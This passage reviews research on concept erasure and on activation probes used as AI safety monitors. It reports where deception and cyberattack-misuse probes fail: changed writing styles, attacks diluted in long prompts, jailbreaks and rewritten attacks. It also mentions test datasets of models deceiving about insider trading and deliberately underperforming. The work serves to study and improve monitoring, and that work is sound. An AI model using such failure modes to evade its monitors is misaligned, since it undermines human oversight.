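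P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y),

where z is the concept and y the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between activations and task exactly as it was. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least on average:

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

W is the same whitening matrix as in LEACE. The columns of U span the space orthogonal to the whitened concept covariance, and the columns of V span the space the activations are projected onto, which must include the whitened task covariance. Setting V = U gives LEACE. The method fails if the two whitened covariances point in the same direction, since P can't both remove and keep that direction.

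The earlier example with one number for gender and one for occupation shows the difference. Suppose the two numbers agree in 90% of the biographies and there is no noise.

| Group | Share | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Female surgeons | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) | (−4, −5) |
| Male nurses | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) | (4, 5) |
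| Male surgeons | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (−0.44, −0.56) |

Among nurses, the second number averages 1 before erasure, 0.36 after LEACE and 1 again after SPLINCE. But SPLINCE restores the average by moving the few male nurses far from their original positions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that the method prioritises preserving the task covariance over keeping changes to the activations small, and that this can distort the activations.

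The table also shows that both erasers keep the same information. Each result depends only on the second number minus 0.8 times the first, and SPLINCE puts that quantity in a different place. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove this in general for erasers that remove the same directions. If one eraser makes two texts' activations identical, those activations differed only along the removed directions, so the other eraser makes them identical too. An invertible linear map therefore connects the two sets of erased activations, and every linear classifier on one set has an equivalent on the other. He and colleagues checked this on the X-rays, where linear probes retrained after SPLINCE and after LEACE gave results that differed by at most 0.009.

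SPLINCE doesn't make erasure last longer. If gender and occupation become independent in new text, a new linear probe can find as much gender information after SPLINCE as after LEACE. SPLINCE can help only when the task classifier stays fixed or is trained with a penalty on large weights.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested both cases. In the first experiment, they built sets of biographies in which being a professor correlated with being male to varying degrees, fine-tuned BERT on each set, applied an eraser to the last layer and refitted a regularised classifier. The test biographies had no correlation between the two. As the correlation in the fitting data grew, SPLINCE preserved accuracy better than LEACE and SAL, including on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst. They found the same pattern when they erased a comment's language and predicted whether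 it was toxic. The fitting and test data in these experiments differed only in one correlation, and the experiments measured accuracy on the task rather than leakage.

For a fixed classifier, they erased stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They then estimated the factor by which one extra unit of each score multiplies the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

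| Model | Stereotype, unchanged | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact, unchanged | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both erasers nearly eliminate the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE keeps more of the factual effect. In the two Llama 2 models, however, SPLINCE makes the factual effect much stronger than it was originally, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it did before. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails when applied to middle layers.

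### Erasing within each occupation

He and colleagues change what the eraser removes. Their task-conditional LEACE hides gender among nurses and among surgeons, but it doesn't try to hide that most nurses are women. Let c₁ be the covariance between activation and gender among nurses, and c₀ the same among surgeons. The formula is

x′ = x − W⁺Q_cW(x − μ).

This method is the same as LEACE, except that Q_c keeps the part of the whitened activation that lies in the span of Wc₁ and Wc₀, which has at most two dimensions. The researcher needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply it to texts whose occupation she doesn't know.

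In the two-number example, women and men in the same occupation differ by (2, 0). Task-conditional LEACE therefore removes the direction (1, 0), and what remains depends only on the occupation number. LEACE and SPLINCE both remove (1, 0.8). Task-conditional LEACE should hold up better than these two if the correlation between gender and occupation changes, as long as the differences within each occupation stay the same. He and colleagues didn't test this, since they tested on new people from the same datasets.

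The price is that gender remains predictable through occupation. The earlier equation for leakage within subgroups already implied this trade-off, and He and colleagues also prove it directly. Take any linear score, and suppose its average among nurses is g₁ for both genders and its average among surgeons is g₀ for both genders. If a share π₁ of women and π₀ of men are nurses, the average score is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for women and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for men. The difference is

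(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).

Hiding gender overall requires this to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer separates nurses from surgeons on average. The same choice applies to a perfect nonlinear eraser, by a similar argument that uses whole distributions in place of averages.

He and colleagues also derive how much LEACE costs a linear classifier. Let Δ be the distance between nurses and surgeons of the same gender, in standard deviations of the classifier's score, and let β = π₁ − π₀. After LEACE, the AUROC for telling female nurses from male surgeons is about

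Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).

If 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses, β is 0.8. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 within each gender then has an AUROC of 0.60 when comparing female nurses with male surgeons. These make up 81% of all nurse-surgeon pairs, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.66.

### Results on X-rays and photographs

The experiments used image models only. This table shows results for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept is the chest tube. All values are AUROCs on new patients.

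| Prediction | Unchanged | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, selected probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

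The conditional eraser recovers about three quarters of the performance that the linear probe loses under LEACE. Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis is about the same with both erasers, but leakage among all patients is higher with the conditional eraser, as the proof shows it must be. Neither eraser does much to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the erased concept.

He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the images to be shared, which largely rules out estimation error. Linear probes then scored near chance after the conditional eraser, but after LEACE they still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Part of what LEACE leaves behind would therefore remain however many images the hospital had.

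The results on celebrity photographs are less impressive. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes on four image models, using photographs of people absent from the fitting data. On average, the conditional eraser cut the main part of the linear loss from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. This improvement was not significant after they corrected for running twelve tests, so the hypothesis they had fixed in advance failed. In most pairs the two attributes correlate only weakly, which left little loss to recover. The method recovered about two thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest correlation. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

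Their formula accurately predicted the damage from LEACE on the photographs, with an average error of about 0.003. It used only measurements made before erasure, so a researcher could estimate the damage before running LEACE.

He and colleagues also tried a method proposed for medical images, which subtracts from each activation the difference that its label predicts. For two classes, this is the same as the label-aware variant of LEACE that EleutherAI describes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier to detect, raising the AUROC of neural networks by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unchanged activations. This is probably because the subtracted difference includes the effect of the diagnosis. For patients who share a diagnosis, the method therefore subtracts too much, and the tube can be detected from the correction itself.

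### Early nonlinear erasers

None of these methods protects against nonlinear probes. In 2022, Ravfogel and others published an early attempt to do so, which extended adversarial linear erasure to kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two activations, and using one amounts to mapping them into a much larger space, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. Erasing the concept linearly in the larger space should therefore defeat classifiers with curved boundaries. But according to He and colleagues, the protection did not transfer across adversaries, so a classifier that uses a different kind of curve can still recover the concept.

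Another approach is to match the whole distribution of activations between the groups. If the distributions for women and men were identical, no probe could predict gender from them better than chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger proposed a density-matching method of this kind in 2025. When Simai and colleagues compared it with their own method on BERT's activations for biographies, it either left considerably more information about gender or lost considerably more about occupation.

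Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, reduces the statistical dependence between activations and a concept, as measured by HSIC. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when two variables are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships. Obliviator trains a network to lower HSIC while keeping other information. It then projects out what still predicts the concept in a kernel's feature space, and repeats both steps. One version uses task labels to decide what to keep. The output can have fewer dimensions than the original activation, in which case one can't put it back into the language model.

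Simai and colleagues criticise Obliviator for preserving information by keeping the HSIC between the original and erased activations high. HSIC reaches zero only for independent variables, but a higher value doesn't mean that more information remains. For example, multiplying every erased activation by a tiny constant loses no information, yet it brings the HSIC close to zero.

### Rebuilding the activation

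Their own method preserves information by reconstruction. An encoder network turns the activation x into an erased version z. A decoder network then has to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c).

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder has no need to keep the concept in z, and the HSIC term penalises it for doing so. If z is independent of the concept, the information it holds about x is

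I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c),

where H is the uncertainty about x given what follows the bar. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so z keeps as much as any version of x that is independent of the concept could.

This guarantee applies to an ideal result, which training on a finite sample may not produce. The theory also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the concept, which isn't true of gender in the biographies. Simai and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with three hidden numbers and varied how strongly one of them depended on the concept. On 2,000 new samples, a neural network probe stayed near chance at every degree of dependence. The two independent numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third unavoidably became harder to recover as its dependence increased.

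On the BERT biographies, occupation accuracy was about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's occupation accuracy was about 56% without occupation labels and 61% with them. The advantage held in three other models, but erasure was less complete in one of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B. For that model, Simai and colleagues compare the methods at a gender accuracy of about 63%, nine or ten points above the accuracy of always guessing "male".

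The erased z has to be decoded before the language model can use it. Decoding every text with the same gender label would give an activation of the original size that depends only on z. But Simai and colleagues found that replacing the activation at every step of text generation can let reconstruction errors accumulate. To steer generated text away from toxicity, they instead added the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation. This changes the output but doesn't erase anything, because the original activation is still there.

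### Staying close to natural activations

MANCE, the eraser from Avitan and colleagues, keeps activations in their original form. It starts from the idea that real activations occupy only a small, curved region of the space, and that leaving this region damages other information. Each round has three steps:

1. A neural network trained to predict the concept gives, for each activation, the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
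2. MANCE finds the nearest unedited activations and works out the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the first direction that lies along these, with more weight on the directions that vary most.
3. It reduces the activation's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

It repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds. The version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread.

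Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and the other 80 use celebrity photographs. Every method can erase more by doing more damage, so they capped the points of accuracy a method could lose on a control task, such as predicting occupation. They then trained a small neural network to recover the concept. The table shows how far the network's accuracy was above the majority baseline on average in the text settings, and how often it was within half a point of that baseline.

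| Eraser | Leakage, at most 1 point lost | At chance | Leakage, at most 5 points lost | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The second number in each "at chance" entry is how many of the 39 settings the method could complete within the limit. With a limit of one point of loss, MANCE++ did so in only 33, so its average leaves out six settings, presumably difficult ones. The paper is also inconsistent about Obliviator, because another of its tables shows only 13 settings within the limit, with no leakage in any of them.

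The gain over linear methods is probably real, because it is large, but the reported leakage of 0.0 is too optimistic. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage on the test set after every round and reported the round with the least. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about one point, so choosing the lowest of many rounds can make a small leakage look like zero by chance. For the photographs, there were only 300 test images per setting, so the standard error is almost three points.

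The data split is a more serious problem. The eraser was fitted on 7,200 training examples, another 2,400 validation examples were used only to decide when to stop training the probes, and 2,400 were kept for testing. The final probes therefore seem to have been trained on the same examples as the eraser. As with LEACE, a probe may fail to detect the concept in examples used to fit the eraser, even if new text still contains it. Training the probe on a fourth set of examples would settle this.

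Avitan and colleagues argue that the gain comes from staying near natural activations. Without that constraint, the method left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the damage limit. But the comparison version also used one step size for all activations instead of limiting each activation's step by the distance to its neighbours. The smaller, adapted steps may account for some of the difference.

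### Comparing the results

This table compares the main results. Naowarat and colleagues reported the LEACE figures for BERT. Simai and colleagues measured both Obliviator and their own autoencoder.

| Eraser | Data | Concept after erasure | Task after erasure | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | BERT, biographies | Gender 58.6% (linear probe) | Occupation 73.5% | New samples, with separate fitting and probe sets |
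| Obliviator, no task labels | BERT, biographies | Gender about 56% | Occupation about 56% | Same dataset |
| Obliviator, task labels | BERT, biographies | Gender about 56% | Occupation about 61% | Same dataset |
| Autoencoder | BERT, biographies | Gender about 56% | Occupation about 74% | Same dataset |
| MANCE++ | 13 language models, biographies | Gender at chance in 12 models | Occupation down by at most 5 points | New samples, but the probe apparently shares the eraser's fitting set |
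| Task-conditional LEACE | RAD-DINO, X-rays | Tube AUROC 0.767 within a diagnosis | Collapsed lung AUROC 0.865 (linear) | New patients |

Only the three rows from Simai and colleagues can be ranked directly. The LEACE row looks competitive because its probe is linear, and a nonlinear one would recover much more. The MANCE++ and autoencoder papers each claim to have the best nonlinear eraser, but neither compares the two. They used different language models and probes, and only Avitan and colleagues set a limit on the damage. The X-ray row has a different kind of target, since its eraser deliberately leaves the tube predictable from the diagnosis.

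The two papers' results do agree on Obliviator. Avitan and colleagues found that it did not reduce gender prediction to chance in any of the 13 models without losing more than five points on occupation, which fits the large drop Simai and colleagues measured. But both groups were promoting a competing method and may have put less effort into tuning Obliviator.

No row covers an eraser fitted on one dataset and tested for leakage on another. A change of dataset could matter even more for a nonlinear eraser than for LEACE. MANCE looks up neighbours among stored activations and is guided by a network trained on the original texts, and both may work poorly on texts with an unfamiliar style or topic.

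### What complete erasure costs

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the concept correlates with the task. Suppose again that half the people are women, and that 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses, while the rest are surgeons. If erasure is complete, an occupation classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is half, the classifier mislabels at least 40% of the women as surgeons and 40% of the men as nurses. Choosing another share doesn't help, so no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time, whichever eraser is used.

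In the full set of biographies, the link between gender and occupation is weaker. TaCo reports 62% accuracy when guessing gender from occupation alone, and the same reasoning then gives a limit of very roughly 90% on occupation accuracy. All the occupation accuracies in the table are well below that, so correlation with gender doesn't by itself explain the losses.

In the photographs, erasing an attribute did more damage to the attributes that correlate with it. Avitan and colleagues used two sets of controls, the five attributes that correlate most with the erased one and the five that correlate least. MANCE++ could erase 39 of 40 attributes with at most one point lost on the least correlated controls, but only 19 with the same limit on the most correlated ones. For Obliviator, the number fell from 15 to 2. A low damage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the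 control is related to the erased concept.

The controls also cover only labelled properties. A classifier for occupation can't show whether erasure has damaged information about a person's education or the tone of the biography. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is a broader check because it covers the whole activation, but the average error can be small even when a property that accounts for little of the activation's variance is lost.

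## Trials of more general probes

Probes often fail on new data because they have learned something that accompanied the concept only in the data they were trained on. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training probes on more varied text, restricting them to a few directions, and changing how the probes combine token scores across a text. Each approach has improved detection on some new data, but the gain depends heavily on how much the researchers already knew about that data.

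### Adding writing styles

Published deception probes often have AUROCs above 0.96 on standard benchmarks. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) tested whether such probes still work when the writing style changes. (A different Kumar wrote the 2022 paper criticising INLP.) He used four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once to answer falsely. For each model, Kumar trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at each answer's last token. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on test answers from the same dataset.

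Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as that of a pirate or a five-year-old, and applied the same probes. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49, from the smallest model to the largest, so the probe for the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probe had learned.

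For two of the models, Kumar added four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the fitting data, trained new probes and tested them on the other four styles. The table gives the average AUROCs in these tests.

| Model | Original probe | Retest, no added styles | Retest, four added styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

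The added styles clearly help, even on styles absent from the fitting data. Kumar concludes that larger models seemed harder to monitor only because the training data were too narrow. But in the retest, the probe for the 27B model scored 0.921 without any added styles, so most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 came from something else.

Kumar attributes the change in the 27B model's results to the layer, since the retest used layer 34 of 62 instead of layer 27. The 4B model's results also changed, but Kumar doesn't explain why. In the retest, the two models do about equally well even without added styles, so the apparent effect of scale may have had more to do with the layer than with the training data.

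It is hard to choose a robust layer using ordinary data alone. In all four models, every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996 on the original style, so the layers were almost indistinguishable. Varied data could help to choose the layer as well as to train the probe.

There is also some doubt about what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model seems to have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. For the two models Kumar checked, the probe distinguished these examples from honest ones just as well as it distinguished successful lies from honest ones. The probe evidently detects the instruction, or an intention the instruction produces, and every test with a new style used the same kind of instruction.

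Kumar didn't test the style-augmented probes on other kinds of deception. The original 27B probe had done badly on these, with an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. Adding pirate and poetic styles to the training data might not help with either.

### How much variety a probe needs

Varied fitting data helps probes for some concepts more than others. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty fitted each probe on up to 590 conversations written by language models and tested the probes on 14 sets of other conversations. The high-stakes sets included doctor–patient dialogues and records of a model using software tools. Each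 instruction-following set had a different kind of failure, such as a needless refusal or an answer based on an outdated document.

The generated conversations imitated the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty removed one kind at a time from the fitting data and tested the probe on that kind. The table shows how much of the AUROC improvement from the full set remained, for generated conversations and for real ones from the same sources as the test sets.

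| Concept | Kinds | Improvement kept, generated data | Improvement kept, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 90% | 76% |
| Reply follows instruction | 6 | About two thirds | 51% |

Probes for high-stakes situations need little training on the kind of conversation they will monitor, but much of what a probe for instruction-following learns from one kind of failure doesn't carry over to another. So a developer who finds that a few varied datasets are enough for one concept can't assume the same for another.

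This also affects how many examples a probe needs. Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L and U are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and k controls its steepness. When n = m, the probe has made half of its total gain. If all the examples were of the same kind as the test conversations, m was only about 7 to 17 for every concept. With mixed examples, the median was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies but 164 for instruction-following, because most of the mixture was of little use for any one kind of failure.

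One can roughly predict how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

K is the number of kinds, and T is the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. If T is 1, examples of any kind work, and R = 1. If T is 0.5, only examples of the right kind help, and R = K. For instruction-following with real conversations, T was 0.59, which gives R = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. With generated conversations, T was 0.80, which gives R = 3, but the measured value was about 5. A developer with only generated conversations could therefore underestimate R and collect too few examples.

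### Restricting the probe to a few directions

Another approach keeps the same fitting data but limits what the probe can learn from them. In the earlier example with datasets A and B, the probe trained on A relied mostly on a number that carried no information in B. Removing that number before training would have lowered the probe's AUROC on A from 0.99 to 0.76 but raised it on B from 0.59 to 0.76.

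It is hard to know which directions to keep. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) took the first 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on a role-play dataset with 231 usable examples of honest and deceptive answers. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Yoo and Skapars then trained probes on subsets of these components and tested the probes on other deception datasets.

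To choose a subset without using the new data, Yoo and Skapars used a language model to rate each component. They showed it the eight role-play examples with the highest values on that component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of them contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details.

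For comparison, another search added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

| Probe | Hiding insider trading from a manager | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
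| Role-play data, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that, with the right components, the role-play data were enough for a fairly good probe on both new datasets. The judge achieved much of the possible improvement for insider trading but little for deliberate underperformance. On a third dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

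Reducing the number of directions doesn't explain the gain by itself, because the 19 components with the most variance transferred much less well on the two datasets in the table. Choosing the components that mattered most to the original probe doesn't explain it either, because they transferred about as badly as all the directions together. Comparing the judge's choice with random sets of 19 components would be a useful further check. The judge left out one component that the search had chosen for both datasets, describing it as a contrast between medical leave and project updates. Either the judge overlooked something more general in it or the search chose it by coincidence.

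In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) got their directions from a separate set of texts. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character, subtracted the average over all characters, and found the principal components of what remained. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then projected every example in their deception datasets onto the first three components and trained probes on the resulting three numbers.

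They built a similar set of directions for sycophancy and tested both sets on ten datasets, five for each behaviour. Probes trained on the three numbers transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. Some did worse on new examples from their own dataset, as expected from the example with datasets A and B. Mahadik and Skapars chart the individual changes but give no average gain in the text, so the method is hard to compare with the judge's choice of components.

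The ordinary probes were also a fairly weak comparison. Mahadik and Skapars trained them on 84 to 599 examples, using activations with thousands of dimensions. They did not rescale the activations, and they used a fixed penalty on large weights. A better-tuned probe might have narrowed the gap. Several of the sycophancy test sets had 40 examples or fewer, so individual results are noisy.

A related method represents each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts, called anchors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), this method raised AUROC from 63.0% to 75.3% for a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. It made almost no difference on average to probes for unsafe content (77.9%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary probes).

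### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed trial of probes intended for a commercial product. The researchers trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 prompts, almost all of them short. They then tested the probes on jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards), conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and prompts hidden among long passages of computer code.

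A standard linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token in a 200-token attack scores 4, each harmless token scores −2, and the probe flags a prompt when the average is above zero. On its own, the attack averages 4 and is flagged. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long prompts in the test, the average is almost exactly −2, so the probe misses the attack.

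Using the highest token score instead of the average causes false alarms, especially for long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens will trigger the alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small neural network and computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

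score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ).

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is a weight that the probe learns to give to relevant tokens, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. One unusual token is less likely to trigger the alarm, and the scores from a short attack are no longer diluted by the rest of a long prompt.

An ordinary attention probe uses the same kind of weights but averages over the whole prompt. The table compares its error rate with those of the selected probe and several alternatives, including Gemini when asked to classify the prompts.

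| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
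| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe works far better than the attention probe on long prompts, even though its training data contained none. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues fixed each probe's alarm threshold on separate validation data, which makes these results more relevant to real use than an AUROC.

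The new design improves results only on the problem it was meant to address. On known jailbreaks and new rewritten attacks, the selected probe did about as well as the attention probe, and it still missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks. The comparison with the linear probe also probably exaggerates the benefit of a new architecture. In a separate test on public datasets, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes the gap to training settings that suited larger probes.

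Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model. The probe classifies the prompts it is confident about and sends the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the uncertainty is large. But if a new kind of attack makes the probe confident that a prompt is harmless, the probe won't send that prompt to the language model.

These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of changing data, and say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

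### What the designers already knew

It's much easier to build a probe for a known change in the data than for an unexpected one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) estimate the difference in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or of factual statements in the training data.

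With the standard pair of instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using examples from three of the ten datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing its results raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the highest of many scores on the test data partly reflects luck. The largest gain was from 0.374 to 0.697, but using the same labels to reverse the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626. By comparison, probes trained on each dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

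Checkervarty's experiments include a similar comparison, between two versions of the fitting data written by language models. For one version, the models received only a definition of the concept and an example. For the other, they also received a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives the AUROC with 590 examples, averaged over four models that wrote the data.

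| Concept | Definition only | With description of the test conversations | Trained on the test sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Reply follows instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For instruction-following, knowing what the test conversations looked like raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Without that knowledge, more data could lower it. When Llama 3.3 wrote the training conversations from the definition alone, AUROC rose to 0.778 with 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 with 590.

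Of these results, the first column comes closest to testing the probes on unexpected data, but Checkervarty still used labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training. A developer who knew nothing about the new data would probably get somewhat worse results.

The other trials also didn't clearly test a probe on a change its designers hadn't anticipated. Sachin Kumar chose all eight styles and then divided them into two groups. Kramár and colleagues designed their probe around the failure on long prompts and selected it after comparing results on the test sets. Its training data didn't include the rewritten attacks, but they were a known threat, and the new design barely helped with them. Yoo and Skapars gave their judge no examples from the new datasets, which makes theirs one of the more demanding tests, but the judge produced a large gain on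 only one dataset.

In a stronger test, the designers would finalise the probe and its alarm threshold first. Someone else would then collect examples of deception or misuse without telling the designers what kinds to expect.
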